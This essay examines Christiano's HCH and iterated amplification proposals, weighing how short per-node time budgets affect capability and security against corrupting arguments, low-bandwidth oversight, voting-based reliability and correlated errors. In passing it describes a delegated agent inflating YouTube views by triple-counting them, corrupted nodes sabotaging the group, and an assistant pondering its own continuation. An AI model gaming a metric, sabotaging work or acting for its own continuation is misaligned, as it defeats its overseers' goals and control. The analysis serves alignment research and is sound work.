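The envoy in the Slate Star Codex story knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but is nowhere near as good a general. Caesar could glance at a battlefield and see which lines were about to break, but he couldn't put that skill into a book.

The computer scientist Wei Dai makes a similar argument about HCH in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), using the example of a translator. She knows more about her two languages than she could explain. Her knowledge lies in the connections between her neurons, and she can use it only when she reads sentences in context, as she did when she learned. If one copy of her gets a noun and another gets a verb ending, neither can use most of what she knows. People might split the task this finely for security, or because the whole is too complex to understand in the time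 allowed.

The second reason makes this a problem about time budgets, but it also suggests that short budgets leave some skills intact. Fifteen minutes is enough for a copy to translate a paragraph with her full skill, but not to notice that the narrator of a 400-page novel has been growing more bitter since the first chapter and choose her words to match. Similarly, a tree of fifteen-minute nodes keeps a doctor's ability to tell at a glance that a patient is seriously ill, but loses much of the skill involved in following patients over many months.

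Dai worried especially about losing the skill of understanding what someone wants. People with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. A copy who sees only a fragment of a request may therefore take it too literally and see no reason to ask what it meant.

Christiano accepts that the tree loses some abilities when people split tasks, but proposes splitting them anyway. He hopes the tree can relearn what it needs from outside data. To learn translation, for example, copies could go through a large collection of translated texts, propose rules and test them. Zhu reports in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* that Christiano expects people to eventually rely on brute statistical regularities, using the fact that X commonly leads to Y without being able to break it down further. Christiano sees the real question as whether a person who had never trained at a task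 would still be "universal" in some appropriate sense, and so could master it with enough help from copies.

Dai replied that copies who do this contribute little beyond carrying out literal-minded steps, so engineers might as well train a machine-learning system on the data directly. Dai also asked why nobody should program the procedure into a computer if people can follow it mechanically. Christiano answered that people restricted to quite small inputs can still do much more than hand-written code. He thought it was more important that iterated amplification could make a working but extremely slow method competitive.

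Relearning is a fairly good answer for translation, where there are millions of examples and copies can compare their attempts with real translations. It is a much weaker answer for skills that leave little data. A scientist's sense of which problems are worth a year of work may come from a few dozen projects, and she never wrote down most of what she learned from them.

The tree has the same difficulty with new skills because nobody in it can practise anything for longer than t, as cousin_it pointed out about calculus.

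### Ideas that are not ready yet

Serial reflection, in which one person thinks for a long time and keeps their memory throughout, also preserves thoughts that aren't yet clear enough to write down. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described struggling with a class of functions, then going on an excursion and forgetting about his mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly saw how the functions were connected to non-Euclidean geometry.

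If Poincaré had handed over to a copy the evening before, he could have left notes on his results, failed attempts and plans, but not on the connection, which he hadn't seen yet. A fresh copy with good notes might have found it anyway, perhaps sooner, because it wouldn't have had Poincaré's habits of thought about the problem. We can't tell from one anecdote. But a chain of short visits would have interrupted whatever was going on in his head during those weeks.

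Brute-force search by many copies might replace a flash of insight. One commenter objected that the copies would need a way to ensure they looked at different solutions and covered them all. Christiano replied that they could pick at random, but this only helps if the number of possible solutions is manageable. There are far too many possible English paragraphs for anyone to find a good idea by picking them at random.

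As Christiano acknowledged, random picking turns the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of evaluating one securely. This puts unclear ideas at a disadvantage. A copy with fifteen minutes can recognise a finished proof, or at least pass its lines on for checking. But if someone suggests that two subjects "feel related" and finding out how would take a month of work, the copy will probably reject the suggestion, usually rightly.

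### Changing one's mind about values

Some of the slowest changes in a person's thinking concern what they care about. Dai argued that people have an inherited and learned starting point for understanding human values, and that they learn more through a process nobody understands, since it involves experience changing the connections in the brain. Dai thought that whatever the people in a tree improvised to replace this process might not work nearly as well.

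Suppose Hugh would come to care much more about farm animals if he lived next to a farm for five years. In a tree, one copy can write down the argument for caring more, but the next copy reads it with Hugh's original feelings and may well find it clever but unconvincing. Increasing t from fifteen minutes to a week makes little difference to a change that takes five years. A week could matter for smaller changes, because Hugh can sleep on a question and notice on Thursday that a conclusion he accepted on Monday bothers him.

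Explicit argument may not make up for the lost experience. In unfamiliar situations, people's quick moral reactions may be badly wrong, and careful reasoning may do better. Dai finds it plausible that reasoning would eventually converge on correct judgments if people had enough time and could talk things over with friendly people. But it could be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and Dai thinks it might converge for only a small fraction of people. A tree can hold an extremely long discussion, but the participants are all copies of Hugh and share his blind spots.

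Short budgets could also weaken a safeguard people normally have, the confusion they feel when their reasoning and gut feelings disagree. If twenty copies of Hugh each approve one step of an argument, they might all miss that it leads to a conclusion Hugh would find appalling. The tree can guard against this by showing a fresh copy only the conclusion and asking for his reaction, which takes a minute. But then some copy has to weigh twenty approvals against one horrified reaction, and people can take months over a question like that.

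In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano granted that moral progress might slow down relative to other kinds of progress if AI couldn't automate it. He wanted an AI that could discuss this risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limited abilities. It could admit ignorance about the long-run problem or leave it to some other process. Dai replied that even this takes some philosophical skill, because the AI has to recognise when to admit ignorance and whom to trust instead. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own mistakes may be hard, but saw no reason to predict a simple systematic error such as overconfidence.

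He also thought one could make the same complaint about thousands of human abilities, such as negotiating treaties or anticipating problems five years ahead. Dai considered philosophy and learning about values special because an AI would rely on them to make up for the other abilities it lacked.

Dai has since warned more generally that AI could be worse at philosophy than at other subjects. Training usually needs huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, which philosophy doesn't offer, and people have a poor understanding of how philosophical progress works. The same problems also make it harder to relearn lost abilities from data. Hugh's copies have no collection of settled moral questions to practise on, whereas the translator's copies can check their work against real translations.

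*Paul's research agenda FAQ* says the agenda doesn't aim to build assistants that make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. Zhu compares what an assistant might offer to ten years of work by 1,000 competent people, who could achieve a good deal in philosophy. Forty million half-hour nodes would supply the same amount of labour, but each node would have at most half an hour to change its mind, while each of Zhu's 1,000 people would have ten years.

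For training a helpful assistant, this may be an acceptable loss, because the people it helps go on living and can change their own minds. The loss is more serious if HCH is supposed to define a person's enlightened judgment, as Christiano originally intended. People hope to reflect further in large part because they might come to care about different things, and a copy who starts again every half hour has very little chance to do so.

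## Does a short time limit protect a person from being corrupted?

If half an hour is too short for Hugh to start caring more about farm animals, it may also be too short for anyone to talk him into something terrible. That makes a short budget attractive as a safety measure, even though it makes the tree less capable.

The danger is that a node stops trying to help. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working on a problem together. He expects each copy to be honest, volunteer useful information and help the group notice its mistakes. A copy might occasionally fail by chance, for example because he feels an irresistible urge to cause destruction on one day in a million, but the others can outvote him. But some inputs might corrupt every copy that reads them. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop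 behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Showing that argument to ten copies instead of one wouldn't help, because it would persuade all ten.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders also mentions blackmail, and inputs that trick people the way specially altered images trick image-recognition software. An attack can also come from inside the tree. Suppose Hugh asks a million copies for plans and picks the one he finds most convincing. Christiano warns that searching hard for whatever a person approves of tends to find the places where that person's judgement goes wrong, so the plan Hugh picks may be convincing for bad reasons.

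Corruption can also spread between copies. Suppose a copy three levels down is summarising a report on trade, and a passage in it convinces him that the whole project ought to fail. He can put the passage in his summary. The copy who asked for the summary has the same weaknesses, so the passage will probably convince him too, and he can pass it on to the copy above him and to everyone he consults afterwards. A short time budget hardly slows this, since copying out a paragraph takes a minute or two and sending a pointer to it takes seconds.

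### Why minutes might be safer than days

A node with less time reads less, so it is less likely to come across a hostile passage. At 240 words a minute, someone with fifteen minutes reads at most 3,600 words, while someone with an eight-hour day can read about 115,000. If one word in a million begins a hostile passage, the first person has about a 0.4% chance of reading one and the second about 11%. Other nodes still have to read the rest of the material, though, so the number of encounters across the whole tree may not fall. Christiano and Saunders both discuss restricting what a node sees by limiting the input itself. The argument from a time limit is a reconstruction.

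A short time limit also makes slow persuasion harder. Dai gave cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of people exploiting others' weakness for extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Cult recruiters usually need weeks or months, so that the newcomer gets used to one strange claim before hearing the next. A node that works for only fifteen minutes doesn't have time for this. This argument is also a reconstruction, and notes weaken it, because a chain of workers can go through the same steps if each accepts the previous worker's conclusion as a starting point. Still, the final worker hasn't had months to get used to the conclusion and might be appalled by it.

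*Paul's research agenda FAQ* is a source for the idea that a node with little time forms fewer plans of its own, although it concerns an AI. In it, Zhu describes a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia, which could serve as the first assistant in iterated amplification. Its developers could keep it weak, for example by "limiting how long it gets to reflect" on each question. They could then train it to accept correction while trusting that it was too limited to do anything dangerous that its overseer wouldn't recognise.

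This doesn't carry over neatly to Hugh, because the developers don't know what the assistant might do with more time, whereas they presumably chose Hugh because they trust him. But people behave differently when they have time to think about their own situation. A copy with a week might wonder what happens to him when the week ends and whether he could do anything about it, while a copy with ten minutes is busy answering the question. Zhu also recommends picturing an assistant like this, instead of a human, inside each box of an HCH tree, in which case the remark applies to nodes directly. Even then, the restriction only concerns the start of the process, because once many restricted assistants work together and leave notes, the group can reflect for as long as it likes.

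The argument from isolation is another reconstruction, and probably the weakest. Someone who spends a week alone in a room, answering questions from people they will never meet, may become lonely or develop odd ideas that nobody corrects, while fifteen minutes alone does no harm. But one could also give the person friends to talk to, as Christiano did in his early sketch.

Testing provides a better argument for short budgets. Christiano imagines testers who look for attacks by thinking up a question every 30 seconds throughout a working year. Ten testers would produce about two million questions. He suspects that even slightly selective testers would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as people who picked questions at random, so he considers it easy to test the equivalent of 100 million random questions. Only questions that look dangerous need a full trial, in which someone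 works for the whole of t. If that is one question in a hundred, the ten testers need 20,000 trials. These would take 2.4 years of one person's work at fifteen minutes each, 77 years at eight hours each, and 385 years at a forty-hour week each.

Short visits also suit imitation, which is why Ought chose fifteen minutes. A day of Hugh's work gives a model 32 complete examples if each visit lasts fifteen minutes, but only one if a visit lasts the whole day. A reviewer trying to find out why an answer went wrong also has much less to look through when the visit was short.

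### What a node may see

Christiano's own proposal for security restricts inputs rather than time. He hopes that people can split any question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. The complexity of a question Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person, asked to come up with a question at random, would come up with Q. A question is therefore simple if such a person is likely to come up with it.

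Pieces of a question are often simpler than the whole, because the same piece can come from many different questions. "When did the strike happen?" might be part of asking whether the strike caused a recession, or whether an election caused the strike. Christiano estimates that if people split each question into 16 pieces, someone who sees one piece should have at most about a 3% chance of guessing the question it came from, so each piece must leave out about five bits of information. If every split makes things simpler in this way, and the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the pieces at the bottom of the tree, then no one in the tree encounters an attack. Christiano doesn't think this definition of complexity can be the right one, but he expects people to find a better one.

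He does guess roughly how many random questions it would take for an attack to appear, though. He feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10^8 random questions would not include an attack on a thoughtful person who has heard about every problem anyone can think of. He feels "pretty unsafe" assuming this for a number like 10^30, and doesn't know where in between the attacks would start.

Saunders turns these numbers into a rule about what an overseer may look at. In low-bandwidth oversight, a node can only process inputs from a fixed, finite set. A set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe, and a set of 10^30 probably wouldn't. The smaller set corresponds to about ten words of typical English, and the larger one to about 38. If the input can be any sequence of words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, even a meaningless one, those lengths fall to about two words and seven.

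Christiano's count of random questions is closely related to Saunders's count of possible inputs, but not identical. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 10^8 questions can have a probability of one in 10^8 or higher. A node that only answers questions at least that common therefore has at most 10^8 possible inputs. Drawing 10^8 questions at random would still miss some of these, since a question with a probability of exactly one in 10^8 has about a 37% chance of never coming up.

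If the set of inputs is finite, random draws are unnecessary. One could give Hugh every input, record what he does, and replace him with the resulting table. This also removes chance failures, because the table always gives the same answer to the same input. If Hugh spends a minute on each of 10^8 inputs, filling in the table takes about 800 years of full-time work. A thousand Hughs could finish that in less than a year, but a table for 10^30 inputs would be infeasible.

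The drawback is that each node sees very little. Hugh can recognise a cat in a photograph at a glance, but a node that may only see a few pixels can't. Christiano tested a possible solution in a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the left ear has two edges that meet at an angle of 60 degrees, and so on. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could classify pictures by following the same steps in reverse.

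That may well work for cats, where people can describe what they see. But much of what people know is hard to put into words. Christiano accepts that his restrictions leave an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. It is an open question whether enough of these overseers could together work out anything a person could. Saunders became more nervous about whether the approach would work once he understood that it relied on low-bandwidth oversight.

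### Can a clock do the same job?

A time limit also restricts what a node can see, since nobody can read a library in fifteen minutes, but the restriction is extremely loose. Saunders equates 10^30 possible inputs, or roughly 2^100, with 38 words of typical English, which works out to about 2.6 bits per word. Someone who reads 240 words a minute reads 38 words in under ten seconds.

| Reading time | Words read | Possible inputs |
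|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 10 | about 10^8 |
| 9.5 seconds | 38 | about 10^30 |
| 1 minute | 240 | about 10^188 |
| 15 minutes | 3,600 | about 10^2,800 |
| Eight hours | 115,200 | about 10^90,000 |

Cutting the time budget from a day to a minute eliminates nearly all the possible inputs, but still leaves far too many for anyone to check. Reducing the number to 10^8 would require a limit of two and a half seconds, which is too short for useful thinking.

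In Saunders's terms, a node with fifteen minutes and no other restriction is a high-bandwidth overseer. Saunders reads Christiano as believing that such an overseer is vulnerable enough to become misaligned after some number of rounds of amplification. If that reading is right, Christiano doesn't expect a fifteen-minute limit to provide security by itself.

Christiano imagines someone who fails badly whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". Reading it takes less than a second, so no usable time limit keeps it out. With a fixed set of inputs, whoever fills in the table will see Hugh fail if the phrase is in the set, and can deal with it. If the phrase isn't in the set, no node will ever receive it.

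A limit on input size doesn't limit time either, because Hugh can spend a week thinking about ten words. In that week he might come up with a dangerous argument himself, but whoever is filling in the table would see what he does at the end of it. Only a restriction on input size makes exhaustive checking possible, but the time budget affects how long the checking takes. With a budget of eight hours per input instead of a minute, a table for 10^8 inputs would take about 385,000 years of work instead of 800.

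The limit on inputs has to cover everything a node sees, including replies. If it applied to each message separately, a node that read a question and three replies could face (10^8)^4 = 10^32 combinations, which is past the number Christiano considers unsafe. So a low-bandwidth node can look at very little before someone else has to take over, however much time it has left. Pointers help because a reply Hugh never opens doesn't count towards the limit.

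### A person in a hurry

A short budget might even make things worse, because people in a hurry have less time to become suspicious. Some of the best evidence for this comes from altered photographs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) changed photographs so that ten image-recognition models would, for example, mistake a cat for a dog. They showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked which of two things each one showed. People made more mistakes than they did when the same alterations were upside down, so lower picture quality wasn't the only cause. In another test, neither answer was correct, and people tended to choose the one the alteration was meant to suggest.

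People with no time limit could generally still see what the photographs showed. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's slower processing, which a brief glimpse cuts short, may protect people. But they also mention the possibility that people with plenty of time are just as easy to fool, only with alterations that nobody can find using this kind of model.

Later work gives some support to the less comforting view and shows that extra time isn't a complete defence. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people looked at altered pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked and still got 13.5% wrong, compared with 8.9% when the alterations were upside down. That gap of 4.6 percentage points is not much smaller than the gap for brief glimpses, which the researchers estimate at 4 to 9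 points across cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and two vegetables. Part of the effect may come from alterations that hide important parts of the picture. But in further experiments with much fainter alterations and no time limit, people's choices still leaned slightly in the direction the models predicted.

Headlines are somewhat closer to arguments than pictures are. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge whether headlines were true. People were right 72.7% of the time with no time limit and 69.6% of the time with a six-second limit. The difference is small, but the limit put little pressure on people, since those in a pilot study without one typically took only 6.9 seconds. The paper also describes an experiment in which Bago and colleagues had people answer within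 seven seconds while doing another mental task, then let them reconsider. The second answers were more accurate, mostly because people believed fewer of the false headlines.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent news items to the phones of 110 people for two weeks. Some items disappeared after seven seconds, but people could take as long as they wanted to judge them. The limit made false news seem more accurate, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, and made no significant difference to true news. This counts slightly against low-bandwidth oversight too, because people became easier to fool even though only their reading time was limited.

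Not every experiment finds that time pressure makes people easier to fool. In *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, time pressure made no reliable difference to how credible people found headlines. In *Email fraud*, people under time pressure made fewer correct judgements about emails, but the effect was small. Fraudsters still seem to think time pressure works, since they often set deadlines. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* mentions an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which deadlines in fraudulent messages made students more likely to respond. A short time budget puts a node under a deadline even if the messages it reads don't set one.

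These experiments all deal with small decisions, most of which take people seconds. Fifteen minutes is more than enough to judge a headline, so we can't directly infer from these experiments whether Hugh is safer with fifteen minutes or with a day. Which is safer depends on how long an argument takes to check compared with how long it takes to read.

At any time budget t, a person is most exposed to arguments that they can finish reading within t but can't refute within t. Suppose an argument takes five minutes to read and its flaw takes another two hours to find. A node with one minute can't finish reading it, and a node with a day has time to find the flaw. A node with fifteen minutes is worst off, because it reads the whole argument, finds it convincing and has only ten minutes left to look for the flaw. The node with a day is still exposed to a three-hour argument whose flaw would take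 a month to find. Shortening t probably helps somewhat, because it should be harder to fit a convincing bad argument into one page than into a hundred. But it also makes Hugh rely more on intuition. Christiano points out that some intuitive answers come without any reasons that a person could examine, and that an attacker could arrange for the most important questions to be ones where Hugh's intuition is wrong.

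If a person in the tree doubts an argument, asking another copy for a second opinion is risky, because that copy has to read the argument too. Christiano suggests having copies check the steps abstractly, for instance by asking whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b, while each copy sees as little as possible of what x, a and b are about. He still finds this general approach plausible, but has since concluded that splitting up the work this way can't be enough on its own.

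A simpler precaution is for Hugh to decide, before anyone copies him, never to act on a surprising argument he hasn't had time to check. Following this rule takes no time and makes a short budget much less dangerous. But the tree would also have to reject brilliant new ideas, because they too are surprising arguments that nobody can check in fifteen minutes.

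## If each person is safe, is the whole tree safe?

Someone who goes wrong one day in a million is very reliable, but a tree may contain a billion copies of him. Suppose each node in cousin_it's tree has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted during its day. With 1.1 billion nodes, about 1,100 will become corrupted and stop trying to help, and the chance that none will is less than one in 10^480.

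Shorter budgets make this worse in one way, because the same work takes more nodes. After the reading overhead, r, a node has t − r left for useful work, so a task that needs T hours of useful work takes T/(t − r) nodes. If p(t) is the chance that a node with time budget t becomes corrupted, the expected number of corrupted nodes is

T × p(t) / (t − r)

A shorter t should make p(t) smaller, but it also makes t − r smaller. Whether there are fewer corruptions overall depends on how quickly p falls.

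This is only an illustrative model, since nobody has measured p(t) or r for people in a tree. It assumes that nodes fail independently, that nobody checks anyone's work, and that corruption doesn't spread.

### When shorter visits help

Suppose a task needs 100 million hours of useful work, each node spends ten minutes reading, and a node given one hour has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption. The last three columns show the expected number of corrupted nodes under different assumptions about p.

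| Time budget | Nodes needed | p is the same for every t | p grows in proportion to t | p grows as t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 3 billion | 3,000 | 600 | 120 |
| 20 minutes | 600 million | 600 | 200 | 67 |
| 1 hour | 120 million | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 8 hours | 13 million | 13 | 102 | 817 |
| 40 hours | 2.5 million | 3 | 100 | 4,000 |

If the danger lies in the question itself, the risk might not depend on t, since every node reads its question. Short budgets would then be a very bad idea.

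If Hugh faces the same risk in every minute he works, such as the risk of a sudden urge to cause destruction, p is proportional to t. The number of corruptions is then proportional to t/(t − r), which falls as t grows. Shortening t therefore leads to more corruptions, unless reading takes no time, in which case it makes no difference.

Short visits help only if p grows faster than t. This could happen if corruption requires two unlikely thoughts in one visit. For example, Hugh might have to convince himself both that the project is harmful and that sabotage would be justified. Doubling his time doubles the chance of each thought, so it quadruples the chance of both. The number of corruptions is then proportional to t²/(t − r), which is smallest at t = 2r, or 20 minutes in the table. If p grows as t^k, with k above 1, the best budget is kr/(k − 1), which is 3r for k = 1.5 and 1.5r for k =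 3.

The safest budget takes a lot of labour. Total labour is T × t/(t − r), which is kT at that budget. For k = 2, everyone spends half their time reading, and the tree does twice as much work as it would without the overhead.

Notes let one copy start from a thought that another wrote down, so the risk depends more on how long the whole chain thinks than on how long each visit lasts. This weakens the case for k above 1, just as it weakens the protection against slow persuasion. So short visits protect people largely by making them forget, which is also the main reason they make the tree less capable.

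### How far a bad answer travels

A corrupted node doesn't necessarily ruin the final answer. Ought points out that a mistake by the person at the top ruins it, but a mistake further down matters only if the people who use the mistaken answer aren't careful enough. A person can take on less responsibility by doing a tiny part of the work and delegating the rest, but then they have to delegate well and say how much others can rely on their reply.

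Suppose each person fails to catch a bad reply with probability q, and a single missed bad reply spoils that person's answer. With ten subcalls per node, the risk multiplies by about 10q at each level, as long as the risk stays small. In cousin_it's tree, with a one-in-a-million chance of corruption per node, the final answer is bad about 88% of the time if people miss half of the bad replies, about 0.1% of the time if they miss one in five, and about 0.001% of the time if they miss one in ten.

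So moderately good checking can make up for an enormous number of nodes. But checking takes time, and someone with fifteen minutes and ten replies can spend at most 90 seconds on each. A node that makes only two subcalls has an easier job, and keeps the risk from multiplying if it catches more than half of the bad replies.

### Asking several copies

Another way to catch bad answers is to ask several copies the same question. Christiano calls this reliability amplification. It combines agents that usually behave well into a group that behaves well much more often. In *Universality and security amplification*, he hopes this can make the destructive urge a thousand times rarer, so that a group has it only one day in a billion.

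In one version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal he approves of, and a proposal with the most votes wins. Let ε be the chance that a copy is corrupted. The chance that two or more are corrupted is about 3ε², and voting doesn't protect the group in that case. If only one is corrupted, the result depends on whether the other two can recognise a good proposal. If they can't and pick at random, the corrupted copy wins a third of the time and the overall risk is still about ε. If they always can, the risk falls to about 3ε². For ε = one in a million, that is three in a trillion, and the expected number of bad decisions in cousin_it's tree could fall from 1,100 to 0.003.

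The three copies need to share their subcalls. If each copy asked his own ten questions, and three new copies answered each question, the bottom level would grow from one billion nodes to 59 trillion.

Voting works extremely well for small, well-defined steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Each call to the model received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and produced one move. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and it finished the puzzle without an error.

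If each vote is right with probability a, which has to be above one half, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right move wins with probability of at least

a^k / (a^k + (1 − a)^k)

At a = 99.9% and k = 3, a wrong move wins about once in a billion votes, so the whole puzzle fails about 0.1% of the time. Without voting, it would almost always fail.

The same analysis favours very small steps. Two long answers rarely match exactly, so voting on them takes many more attempts. By the paper's formula, with 99% accuracy per move, reliably solving a million-move puzzle costs roughly twice as much if each call produces 100 moves instead of one, and about 17,000 times as much if each call produces 1,000. This is probably the best argument that a tree of very short visits could be more reliable than a few long ones.

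But the puzzle is unusually favourable. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance, and they distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. Every move also had a single right answer. Christiano points out that voting can fail when there are many good answers. Suppose each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies who picked different good answers can't agree with each other, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the risk of choosing it never falls below 1%. Hugh's copies will agree on 3 × 5019, but they may well suggest three different ways to attack a mathematical problem.

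On longer projects, three copies may each have a different plan in mind. If the group adopts the next step of one plan, only the copy who thought of it knows how to continue, and the others can't take over if he later becomes corrupted. Christiano therefore wants the copies to build a shared version of whatever each has in mind. This should be easier with short visits, because a copy who arrived fifteen minutes ago has few plans that aren't in the notes.

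On the other hand, discussing and voting take time away from the work. If a node has fifteen minutes and spends five reading and five arguing, it has only five left to think. If it has a day, the same ten minutes hardly matter. Christiano was unsure whether the group could make up for the lost time.

### When the copies share a weakness

Voting makes things worse if each copy is more likely than not to answer a question badly. Suppose Hugh answers a certain question badly 60% of the time. A majority of eleven copies will then answer it badly about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98% of the time.

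A commenter on Christiano's proposal made the same objection. Christiano replied that reliability amplification starts from agents who behave well on every input, apart from rare random failures. It isn't meant to handle inputs that corrupt nearly everyone, which he treats as a separate problem of security. That division is reasonable, but it means the 3ε² calculation applies only if someone has already solved the security problem, which is harder.

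*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a formula for the value of repeated answers. If the errors of N agents have correlation ρ, the agents are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand copies of Hugh are equivalent to fewer than ten independent people.

The researchers tested teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, using 13 fairly small language models. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time. Having the copies vote closed almost none of that gap, because they tended to choose the same wrong answers.

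Letting the copies read each other's answers and try again helped much more, raising accuracy by 26.5 percentage points with one teammate and 26.6 with 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of the gain came from the chance to reason, because the instructions had told the models to answer before explaining. This suggests that when nodes are extremely rushed, giving each one a little more time can help far more than adding nodes.

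One could also use different people instead of copies of Hugh, but they may still make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer.

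Something similar happens with people. In Fiechter and Kornell (2021), *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, people saw between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and estimated how many there were. Averaging several estimates from one person improved accuracy. But after twelve practice rounds with feedback, a person's estimates varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, while averaging different people's estimates still did. If this carries over to HCH, a well-trained Hugh would be a better node, but his copies would be less useful as checks on each other.

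Copying Hugh at different times might help. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people answered general-knowledge questions twice. Averaging the two answers helped more when people gave them three weeks apart than one right after the other. But copies of Hugh made three weeks apart would probably still share a weakness he has had all his life.

### Bob, the table and the manual

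A tree can also go wrong when every person in it is trying to help. Saunders describes three ways to picture a node, which give different reasons for trusting the whole tree.

The Mechanical Turk picture takes its name from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In it, each node is a hired worker, Bob, who sees one question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or asks other workers. We might trust this tree because Bob means well and reasons in human ways, and because other people can read his messages.

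In the Lookup Table picture, no one works in the tree while it runs. A team of safety researchers led by Alice has written down 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each question, the team has written the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the replies. The tree's safety depends on how well the team designed these rules, and the team can use tests and proofs to support its design.

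The Overseer's Manual picture combines the two. Alice's team writes a manual on how to break questions down, and Bob studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. Bob takes the place of a table that is too large to write down. Saunders compares him to a translator, because people can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list all the translations.

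Saunders thinks the Mechanical Turk picture leaves out an important part of why the tree might be safe. He would find it hard to trust such a tree as it grew, because the workers might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. Bob's good intentions can't prevent this if he sees only a fragment of what is going on. Someone has to design the way questions get broken down with these dangers in mind, although Saunders leaves open how much design is necessary.

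The time budget affects which picture fits. With a day, Bob can notice that a rule gives a strange result and work out what Alice would have wanted. With a minute, he can do little more than look up the rule, so Alice's team has to foresee much more. (At least he can learn the manual before anyone copies him, so studying it doesn't use up his time budget.)

Dai objected that the table and the manual give up part of what made Christiano's approach attractive. Dai quoted the researcher Daniel Dewey, who thought the approach would cope better with unexpected problems because it learns to reason in ways people endorse. It doesn't require researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building the system. But if Alice's team has to write down all the rules in advance, and Bob merely applies them, the researchers seem to need to find and solve those problems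 in advance after all.

Saunders agreed to some extent. With a lookup table, the team needs some way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of resources. Someone following a manual can correct some mistakes himself, for example by understanding a question despite a typo, although low-bandwidth oversight limits what he can notice. Saunders also argued that a table can be much larger than a formal theory of reasoning, so the team has room to add many protections, such as versions of every question with typos or a thousand checks for signs that something has gone wrong. He concluded that the task might be easier than formally solving all the problems of reasoning, but would still be tricky.

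I think Dai's objection is strongest for very short budgets. Adding a thousand checks helps with the kinds of failure Alice's team has thought of, but a person with one minute is very unlikely to notice any other kind.

### Counting views

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example of how well-meaning people can lose track of a goal as they pass work to each other. Suppose someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, which sounds reasonable. Another group is given that task without knowing its purpose, and increases views by counting each one three times. The tree has then worked hard at something the person at the top never wanted.

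Short budgets make this more likely because they favour deep trees and short messages. If each level preserves the purpose of a request 99% of the time, the purpose survives ten levels about 90% of the time and a hundred levels about 37% of the time. Even a detailed explanation may not prevent misunderstanding. A researcher who had worked in bureaucracies pointed out that in software companies, bosses often explain the whole problem and their staff still solve the wrong one.

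In Yudkowsky's more extreme version of the argument, good and moral people each operate one part of a Turing machine. Even if they can refuse to write a symbol, their goodness won't affect what the machine does, because none of them knows whether a given symbol serves a good or bad purpose. The commenter who worried about searches with a wide state similarly concluded that if people just carry out their steps faithfully, it hardly matters whether they are aligned. The outcome depends on whether someone chose a good method for combining the steps, and choosing one may be as hard as the original alignment problem.

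Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that he wasn't assuming that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific pressures, such as a search for whatever scores highest on some measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search together, which would bring back the original problem. Avoiding this depends on whether people can split up the thinking in a way that keeps its purpose clear, which he considered a question for experiments.

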